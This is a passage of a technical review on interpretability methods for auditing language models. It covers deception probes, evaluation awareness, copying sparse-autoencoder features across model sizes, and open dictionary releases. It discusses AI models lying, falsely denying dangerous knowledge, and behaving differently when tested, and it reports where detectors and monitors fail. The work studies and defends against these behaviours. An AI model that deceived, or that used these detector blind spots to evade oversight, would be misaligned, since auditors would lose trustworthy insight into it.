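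Recognising a harmful request takes less knowledge of this kind, and the small models did much better at it. For a Qwen2.5 model with one billion parameters, the fitted law gives an AUROC of about 0.95. The error still fell by about a quarter with each doubling of model size, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and compared the detectors' accuracy with the models' general ability instead of their size. All four detectors were more accurate on models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many capability tests. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean identical orderings. General ability depends on both size and training, so it probably describes the trend better than parameter count does. This is a reason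 for someone limited to small models to pick a recent, well-trained one.

A detector with higher accuracy on these tests may still fail in an audit. In the main comparison, prompts led the models to lie. When researchers used models trained to lie, one detector's median accuracy fell from 85% to 52%, and another's fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance when both classes count equally. Auditors worry most about dishonesty that comes from training, so this drop is a more serious problem than the difference between small and large models.

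### Different lies need different probes

A deception probe may also fail because it learned the wrong kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They put simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. They varied the instructions to train separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

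On ten test sets, a probe trained with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each set gave 0.797. The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of the 16 kinds.

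The largest gain came on a test that gives models a reason to deny facts they have learned. The generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Those probes may have picked up incidental differences between the examples, but the activations clearly contained the information needed to separate lies from honest answers. Someone who tried only the generic probe might have concluded that a 9-billion-parameter model does not represent this kind of lie.

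Probe performance seems to depend on the choice of instructions about as much in large models as in small ones. Across 2,000 probes with different settings on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. When Natarajan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 71.0%.

Moustafa and colleagues found a more extreme failure in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained probes mainly on ordinary fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on cases where the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. The standard linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.14, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A probe trained on the same kind of denial reached about 0.95 with the help of a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, so the model's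 activity did distinguish these lies from honest answers.

### Sparse features against raw activity

Moustafa and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary makes deception easier to detect. They used Gemma-2-27B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 31 of 46. They trained one set of probes on raw activations and another on feature strengths, using the same 1,000 examples for both. They then tested both sets on four kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of the standard linear probe. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of each test set, again with the follow-up question.

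| What the model lies about | Raw activity | Features | Raw, same kind of lie | Features, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Exam answers, in a harmful setting | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Having dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The features did about as well as the raw activity or slightly worse. Most scores in the first pair of columns are at or below chance, so comparing them shows little about what the dictionary preserves. The second pair is better evidence because the probes had suitable training examples. Those scores differed by at most 0.03 with and without the dictionary, so the dictionary kept most of the information about whether the model was lying.

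The probes could combine all 131,072 features, so their results do not mean that the dictionary contains a deception feature. The information may be spread over many features with no obvious connection to lying, and an auditor who looks for one well-labelled feature could still find nothing. The result also comes from one layer of one model, which is not a small one.

It agrees with the broader finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that feature-based probes seldom beat ordinary ones. They mention a possible exception in a 2024 experiment by Bricken and others on synthetic text about biological weapons, where feature-based probes sometimes did better if they combined information from several tokens.

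### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and two studies have conflicting results on whether it grows with model size.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a probe direction for each layer from 203 pairs of contrasting prompts, tested it on 400 others, and used the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5. Larger models generally scored higher.

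The evidence for a law is weak. The paper names only ten models across the four families it includes. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and the largest Gemma 3 model did not fit the pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, partly because they suspected that the models had seen test material during training, but Qwen's scores also did not rise with size. Choosing the best layer also favors larger models, because they usually have more layers to choose from.

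*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same prompts on 11 models and included more sizes per family. Two checks found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. The table gives the best AUROC, the position of the best layer as a fraction of the model's depth, and the model's accuracy when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

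| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
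| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

As the models grow, the scores go up and down in Qwen and fall in Gemma 2. With 400 test prompts, the sampling error in each score is roughly 0.025. The drop between Qwen's 3-billion and 7-billion models is probably too large to be noise, but the difference between its two largest models could be noise. The smallest Llama had the highest AUROC of all. These results are hard to reconcile with a general power law.

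The best layer moves from near the end of the small Qwen models to the beginning of the large ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference between testing and ordinary use more abstractly, so that a probe can detect it in earlier layers. The result for the 14-billion-parameter model does not support that explanation. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 means the first one, and Manek read the residual stream before that layer's attention had run. At that point, the stream contains only the vectors for individual tokens, so the probe's score can depend on which words are in the prompt but not on anything the model has computed from them.

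The probe direction has a similar problem. Manek calculated it from the token for the answer letter, such as A or B, so in the first layer it can reflect only the vectors for those letters. The AUROC of 0.754 at that layer seems more likely to come from a coincidence of vocabulary than from awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues also got their best results for Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B at layers 2 and 3, where the model has done very little processing.

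The models' own answers are more direct evidence, although they depend on how the question is worded. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was right 77% of the time, while the 27-billion version was close to chance. The 1-billion Llama was also close to chance despite its high AUROC, and only 60% of its answers were in a usable form. On this test, at least, an auditor could study evaluation awareness more easily in the smallest Gemma 2 model than in the largest.

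## Copying a small model's features into a larger one

Training a probe on each model separately can show that a small model and a large one both distinguish lies from honest answers, but not whether they represent the difference in corresponding ways. To test that, researchers can translate a direction from the small model into the large one and check whether it still separates lies from honest answers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) translated whole dictionaries of features by training a simple map from one network's internal activity to another's, a method called model stitching. If a simple map works well, the two networks probably organise much of their information in the same way.

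### Two maps between residual streams

Let $x_S$ be the small model's activation for a token and $x_L$ the large model's activation for the same token. Chen and colleagues train one map up and one map down:

$$T_\uparrow(x_S) = U x_S + u \qquad\qquad T_\downarrow(x_L) = V x_L + v$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are matrices and $u$ and $v$ are constant vectors, so each number in the output is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Training makes the following loss small:

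$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\uparrow(x_S),\, x_L\bigr) + \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\downarrow(x_L),\, x_S\bigr) \\ & + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x_S)),\, x_S\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x_L)),\, x_L\bigr) \end{aligned}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the entries of two vectors. The first two terms make each translation match the other model's actual activations. The last two penalise the maps when translating an activation to the other model and back does not recover the original. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, which gives all four terms equal weight.

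They trained the maps on web text for three pairs of models: two sizes of Pythia (a family of open models built for research), two sizes of GPT-2, and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. The models in each pair share training data and split text into tokens the same way. To test the maps, they ran text through the early layers of one model, translated the activity, and used the later layers of the other model to predict the next token. The table gives the average prediction loss, where lower is better. The percentages are relative to the model that makes the prediction.

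| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

The GPT-2 hybrid that starts in the small model does about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Chen and colleagues regard the weaker model as the bottleneck, which makes sense because the later layers can only use what the earlier ones computed. But the Pythia and Gemma hybrids do worse than the small model alone, so the translation must also lose information. The Gemma hybrid's loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, compared with about 12 for the 2B model and 11 for the 9B model.

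### The copied dictionary

To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, you can translate the large model's activation down, run the dictionary, and translate the reconstruction back up. These three steps collapse into a single new dictionary. Putting the down map into the encoder formula gives

$$e_i \cdot (V x_L + v) + b_i = (V^\top e_i)\cdot x_L + (b_i + e_i \cdot v)$$

and the decoder works out in the same way, so the copied dictionary is

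$$e_i' = V^\top e_i, \qquad b_i' = b_i + e_i \cdot v, \qquad d_i' = U d_i, \qquad c' = U c + u$$

Each feature keeps its number and label but gets new directions. Without further training, the copies are better than random dictionaries but clearly worse than ones trained on the large model. The Gemma dictionary leaves 21% of the variance unexplained in the 2B model, and its copy leaves 42% unexplained in the 9B model. The unexplained share rises from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia.

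A copy can also be the starting point for training a new dictionary. On Pythia 160M, dictionaries that started from a copy reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than those that started from random numbers. This figure includes the compute for the maps, about 1% of a full dictionary run, but not for the small model's own dictionary, which took about two thirds as much as one for the large model. The method therefore saves compute only for someone who already has the small dictionary or wants both. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but not on Gemma. For both Pythia and GPT-2, their fitted curves fall more slowly when training starts from a copy, so the advantage may shrink in longer runs, though they describe the fits as approximate.

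### What the copy cannot read

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. The down map turns 3,584 numbers into 2,304, so the 9B model's activity can change along at least 1,280 independent directions without affecting the copied dictionary. The copy's encoder and decoder matrices have a rank of at most 2,304, so its reconstructions are also confined to 2,304 dimensions. A wider dictionary for the small model would not help, because its input would come through the same down map.

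The toy example with French, code and flattery shows how copying can fail. Suppose a larger model stores these three concepts in its first two dimensions, as before, and uses a third dimension for a new concept, biding one's time before a betrayal. The down map drops the third number. A sentence with the new concept at strength 2 gives the activation $(0, 0, 2)$, which becomes $(0, 0)$, so every copied feature stays at zero. If the model instead stores the concept along $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the activation is $(1.2, 0, 1.6)$ and the map returns $(1.2, 0)$. The copied French feature then activates at strength 1.2, which is worse than no activation because a researcher could mistake it for a finding.

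A random direction in the 9B model would have on average 64% of its squared length inside the 2,304 dimensions that the copy can read, so the copy should be able to read at least part of most concepts. But the maps are trained to reduce average squared error, which favours directions that are often active. Rare concepts add little to that average, so the copy may miss many of the concepts an auditor cares about. Further training on the large model removes the limit, because it can move each feature in all 3,584 dimensions, but then the auditor still has to train a dictionary for the large model.

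### Which features keep their role

Chen and colleagues also compared how features affect predictions before and after copying. For each feature, they multiplied its strength by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token. They correlated this product between the small model and the large one.

To sort the features, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content. Features active on every version of a sentence, such as one for nouns after "the", counted as structural. The rest, such as one for geometry, counted as semantic. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or poorly. The sorting is rough, since a feature for the word "But" would count as structural. Features for deception or flattery depend on meaning, so they probably belong to the semantic group, whose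 transfer is harder to predict.

Three features with known functions in GPT-2 small were copied into GPT-2 medium. Two of them, called entropy features, write mostly to a part of the residual stream that the output layer hardly uses, and their copies did the same. The third turns off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token. Its copy did this to a head in GPT-2 medium but had the opposite effect on another head. A copied feature can therefore keep its old function and gain a new one, so an auditor should test what it does in the large model.

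### Uneven results for language steering

For the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues tested directions that make a model answer English prompts in another language. They built each direction from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. The table gives the share of 163 answers that were in the right language, for six of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own direction | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction copied from 2B |
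|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |

Greek is the most useful case for auditors because it shows that a failed transfer is weak evidence that a concept is missing. Both models have a direction that reliably produces Greek, but the map does not take one to the other. Someone who saw only the 4% result might conclude that the 9B model had no such direction.

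Oddly, the copied French direction works far better than the 9B model's own, and the same is true for Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. The cause seems more likely to be a problem with the 9B model's directions than a weakness in its French. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio of the copied direction's performance to that of the model's own at 1, so these languages count as perfect transfers.

Transfer worked better for languages common in the web text used to train the maps. If frequency is the cause, adding examples of a rare concept, such as deception, to that text might help. The maps would probably also need chat data. When Chen and colleagues used copied directions to try to make the assistant versions of Gemma follow formatting instructions, the effects were weak. They suspect that the maps, trained only on web text, could not translate the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

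### Safety concepts

Bello and colleagues tested safety concepts, which Chen and colleagues did not, but they used steering directions rather than dictionary features. They mapped directions for 13 traits from Gemma 2 2B to 9B and asked the 9B model multiple-choice questions about each trait. They then correlated the model's preferences when steered with the copied direction with its preferences when steered with its own. The average correlation was 0.98 for believing that humans are not watching, 0.96 for willingness to use physical force for good ends, and 0.81 for corrigibility (accepting correction).

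These figures probably overstate the success. The same model answers the same questions in both conditions, so the correlation between its preferences would be exactly 1 if neither direction had any effect. A better test would correlate the changes in preferences that the two directions cause and include random directions for comparison.

Bello and colleagues also report that the two models' separately trained dictionaries are close to linearly related, but their numbers don't support this. They tried to predict each of the 2B dictionary's 16,384 feature directions from the 9B feature with the same number, which left a total error of about 114. If every direction has length 1, as is common, the total to explain is $\sqrt{16384} = 128$, and fitting completely unrelated directions would leave about 113. A poor fit is expected, because features in separately trained dictionaries are numbered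 arbitrarily.

Matching features by when they are active avoids this problem. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) matched features this way between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and measured how well the matched sets aligned, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best pair of middle layers scored 0.73, compared with less than 0.04 for random matches, while early layers scored about 0.35. They examined everyday concepts, such as emotions, time and nature. They suggest that practitioners could build tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model, but the copied Gemma dictionary left 42% of the variance unexplained, which is evidence against this.

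Some work from 2026 comes closer to safety, but it compares models of similar size or stays entirely among small ones:

- Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The copied probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 cases.
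- *Rift* reports that a deception probe trained on Qwen also works on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, after a conversion that puts all the models' activations into a common form.
- *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) asks whether the emotion directions Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are peculiar to that model. It compared 21 emotions in 12 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across five of the six model families, the pattern of similarities between emotions was much the same, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The study did not include Claude.

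Features that have the same meaning in two models may affect their outputs differently. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Descriptions written for one model often fitted the others, but measures of how features affected the output correlated at only about 0.48 between models. When the researchers attached a new model with a plain linear map, the dictionary explained only 69% as much variance as one trained for that model. Training a new encoder and decoder for the shared dictionary raised this to 98%. Linear copying can therefore lose a lot even between models of similar size.

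### Much larger models

All six models in the study by Chen and colleagues have fewer than ten billion parameters. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a much wider size gap by mapping a direction from Qwen3-1.7B into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, the largest of which is more than a hundred times the size of the source model. The direction makes a model spend less of its written reasoning on doubting and rechecking its work. With the strength tuned for each model, it shortened answers to maths problems by 30–35% in all three larger models, while random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer.

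Reading the larger models was harder. Vitenko trained a tool on the 1.7B model to describe an activation in words and then rebuild the activation from the description. It recovered 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model but only 33% on the 8B model and 39% on the 30B model. Vitenko also looked at places where the small and large models read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The tool's descriptions were mostly about the text and reflected this difference only weakly, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. A small model's dictionary could mislead an auditor in the same way, by giving sensible readings that capture little of what is particular to the large model.

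A large model may also have many features with no counterpart in the small model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) tested four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and found more features in each larger one. But it allowed more features to be active at once in wider models, so part of the increase may come from the method.

Crosscoders are better suited to finding such features because they learn a single dictionary from two models and can reveal features that matter in only one of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models in each pair come from different developers, so any differences could have causes other than size. Comparing a small and a large model from one family would better isolate the effect of size.

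None of these experiments includes a production model, so they do not cover the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Outside researchers can't test those features this way on their own, because training the maps requires activations from both models on the same text. A company could map its large model's flattery feature into one of its small models and test whether steering with it produces flattery there. If it did, and random directions did not, the small model would have a working counterpart. A failed test would not show that the small model lacks one, because the map could be at fault, as it was for Greek.

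## Open dictionaries for whole model families: Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Researchers can compare models of different sizes without a map between them by training a dictionary on each model in the same way and searching every dictionary with the same examples. Few outside groups can afford to train that many dictionaries, but Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have each released a set for a family of open models.

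### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 features for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer. At four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model), there are also dictionaries with 64,000 features and, for the residual stream only, a million. The million-feature dictionaries are about as wide as the smallest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which contained the praise, secrecy and unsafe code features. The targets for how many features are active at once are the same for every model size.

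McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. They then made a second version of each dictionary for the chat-tuned models by training it further on conversations. The user messages came from two public collections, but each chat-tuned model wrote the replies for its own dictionary, so the chat dictionaries for different sizes learned from different text. If the 270-million-parameter model seldom writes a coherent lie, its dictionary's training text contains few examples of one. The base-model dictionaries are better for a strict comparison of sizes, and the chat versions are better for studying how an assistant behaves.

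For one combination of width and sparsity, the release includes extra dictionaries trained from different random seeds. An auditor can use them to check whether a feature reappears when the seed changes, which was the main concern in the called-shot objection to the Sonnet study.

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), explains that the release goes up to 27 billion parameters because some behaviours appear only at scale. Its example is C2S Scale, a model of that size that helped discover a possible new pathway for cancer therapy. This is a scientific ability that has little to do with deception or flattery, and the released dictionaries were for models other than C2S Scale. The announcement gives no example of a safety-relevant feature that is present at 27 billion parameters and missing at 1 billion.

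Google DeepMind shows one safety-relevant feature from Gemma Scope 2, for online scams and fraudulent emails. The feature is active on "discounted", "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam". The last phrase sounds like part of a warning, so the feature probably responds to the topic of scams in general. Google DeepMind doesn't say which size of model the feature came from and shows no steering with it, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of model size.

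### Qwen-Scope and the trap in a simple comparison

*Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, covers seven models. The Qwen team trained dictionaries on the residual stream of every layer, using text from its own pretraining data, and kept the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token. Almost none of the features were dead. In the table, K stands for 1,024.

| Model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Dictionary width | Version |
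|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | Base |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | Base |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32K and 128K | Base |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | Base |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | Base |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | Chat-tuned |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32K and 128K | Base |

Suppose a researcher finds a flattery feature in Qwen3.5-27B but not in Qwen3.5-2B. The larger model has more parameters and a dictionary 2.5 times as wide, and it is the only one of the seven models tuned for chat. Any of these differences could explain the result.

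Differences in dictionary width alone could explain why a feature is found in the larger models but not in the smallest. For a concept that appears once in 50,000 tokens, the $pA$ of the frequency rule is about 0.7 for the 2B dictionary, 1.3 for the 9B and 1.6 for the 27B. The 2B dictionary would probably lack the feature and the other two would probably have it, even if all three models represented the concept equally well.

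Qwen-Scope does contain two much better pairs. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are both base models with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and each has a 32K dictionary with 50 active features per token. The same holds for Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In each pair, the larger model has about 18 times as many parameters. It is also a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, so the two models differ in more than size. But each pair holds the residual stream width fixed while the parameter count changes, which Wu and Wei could not do in their study of probes.

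Comparing one release with the other is riskier. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) used dictionaries from both. The Gemma dictionaries had 16,384 features and a reconstruction error of about 14%, while the one for a late layer of Qwen3-8B had four times as many features and an error of about 34%. A researcher who matched the two families by width would still be comparing dictionaries of very different quality.

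### What a fair test would need

Gemma Scope 2 provides most of what is needed for a fair comparison across model sizes. A researcher could take the base dictionaries for all five sizes, at the same four depths and with the same widths and sparsity targets, and run one set of labelled examples through all of them. The researcher would use half the examples to pick the best feature in each dictionary and the other half to score it.

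The search should use examples because labels are unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* reports that Gemma Scope features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive on most of the lies told in its game. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

The examples also need varied wording, because a feature that seems to be missing in one model may just be more sensitive to the phrasing. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns, such as turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel". Some of the features for the plain noun turned off, whereas all of them should have stayed active if features simply added up.

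Comparing models at the same dictionary width probably puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. A feature that appears at 27 billion parameters but not at 1 billion, with the same width, is especially informative because it appeared despite this disadvantage. Running all four widths would show whether the small model needs a wider dictionary for the feature to appear.

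#### The probe check

A probe on the raw activations shows how much information a feature could have captured. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a probe on the chat-tuned Gemma 3 1B could predict whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. No feature closely matched the probe's direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.198), and most of the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt reflected formatting. Someone who searched only the dictionary could easily have concluded that the model did not represent the difference.

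Probes themselves get better with size, so a fair test should compare each feature with the probe on the same model. One simple measure is the share of the probe's above-chance score that the best feature achieves:

$$r = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{feature}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - 0.5}$$

Suppose the best truth feature scores 0.70 in a small model and 0.80 in a large one. Suppose also that the probes score 0.82 and 0.94, as they did on the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Then $r$ is 0.63 in the small model and 0.68 in the large one. The feature scores would differ mostly because the concept is harder to read from the small model's activity, and only a little because of the dictionary.

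Two sizes would not be enough to establish a trend. Wu and Wei fitted their law to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and predicted a probe's error on the next size to within 0.02 in 7 of 12 cases. With six sizes in the fit, they did so in 10 of 12. Gemma 3's five sizes span a factor of 100, which should be enough for a rough curve. The models may still differ in training as well as size, and no choice of dictionary can correct for that.

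#### The steering check

The last step is to amplify and remove the feature in models of every size, compare the effects with those of random features, and measure how each model's general ability changes. The researcher also needs to know how often each model shows the behaviour without steering.

That rate can vary a lot within one family. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of its prompts at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then complied. Removing a feature that contributes to unsafe answers could therefore lower the rate by at most 6.2 percentage points in the 1-billion model, compared with 14.5 in the 27-billion model. Reporting the change as a share of each model's starting rate would make the models easier to compare, although the estimate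 is noisier when that rate is low.

### The nearest existing comparisons

No paper seems to have reported this full test on features for deception, flattery or power-seeking, though a forum or blog post may have. Several studies have used parts of the design on other subjects.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) comes closest in structure. It compared the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, each with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features, at layers 65% and 85% of the way through. It studied how models answer multiple-choice questions, picking candidate features on one set of questions and testing interventions on another. The clinical study used the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models at matched depths. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used the 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models to test whether feature labels stay accurate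 across languages and rewordings, and found the same main pattern at all three sizes.

Both studies used dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma. By the frequency rule, dictionaries of that size would probably miss concepts much rarer than one in 16,000 tokens, so anyone who borrows these designs to look for treacherous turns would do better to use the wider dictionaries.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained sycophancy probes on the features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, as a step towards correcting the behaviour by fine-tuning. But those probes combine many features from several layers, so they cannot show whether either dictionary has a sycophancy feature.

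*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries trained on chat-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These would fill a gap in Qwen-Scope, and the team promised to release the weights later. The dictionaries cover every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the largest. The team found that raising selected features made the models refuse more requests. However, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a feature for apologising could pass the test.

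*REINS* (2026) compared several ways of using dictionary features to make the 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base models safer. At both sizes, suppressing harmful continuations and separately strengthening refusal worked better than using a single steering signal. The two sizes are too close to show much about the effect of scale.

#### Toxicity features at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters

The nearest thing to a size comparison on a safety-relevant feature is in *Qwen-Scope* itself. The Qwen team looked for features that detect toxic text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. For each feature $f$ they computed

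$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

where a feature fires on a text if it is active on any token. They ranked the features by this difference on 4,000 texts and tested the best ones on the other 1,000. Their classifier had no further training. It called a text toxic if any of the chosen features fired, and they tried it with one, two, five and ten features.

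On English text, the classifier's F1 score was above 0.90 at the best layer of each model. F1 combines the share of toxic texts the classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic. Calling every text toxic would score 0.67 here. Using more than a handful of features brought little improvement in either model.

The team then applied the features it had found in English to the other languages. These features worked well on Russian and French and less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. They transferred better and more consistently in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the best layers were also deeper. That would fit the idea that larger models have more abstract features, but the larger model's dictionary was also twice as wide (64K rather than 32K). Testing both models with dictionaries of the same width would have separated the two explanations.

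The English result is more useful than the difference between the models because it shows that a 1.7-billion-parameter model can have features that separate toxic from clean text, even when the dictionary is rather narrow. Toxic English is easier to detect than deception, though, because it often contains recognisable words. The Qwen team did not compare the features with a probe on the raw activations or with random features, and it did not steer with them. The features detect toxic text well, but it is not known whether either model uses them when it writes such text.

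### Side effects of feature interventions in Gemma 2

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, July 2026) gives a reason to include ability tests at every model size. Luo, Liang and Xuan compared intervening on refusal-related features with steering along a single direction computed without a dictionary. They did this in chat-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.1-8B. For the 2-, 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, they matched the two methods by the size of the change each made to the residual stream, then tested the models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

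The table gives the difference between the two methods, in percentage points, over three strengths of intervention.

| Model | General knowledge with features | Arithmetic with features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 to 19 lower | 44 to 50 lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No clear difference | 6 lower at the highest strength only |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 lower at the highest strength only | 9 lower at the highest strength only |
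| Gemma 2 27B | Not reported | Not reported |

Even the lowest strength severely damaged the 2-billion-parameter model, which may be partly because its residual stream is narrower. The largest interventions in the table for Gemma 2 2B and 9B involved 1,600 features, which can span up to 69% of the stream's dimensions in the 2B model but only 45% in the 9B model. Intervening on the same number of features may therefore be a much broader change in the smaller model.

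Removing large groups of features can also damage a model with 9 billion parameters. When Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 random features from the 9B model, its arithmetic score fell from about 70% to 38%, while its general knowledge hardly changed. The 2B comparison is between refusal features and a direction, with no random features as a control, so the arithmetic losses there could come from removing many features of any kind.

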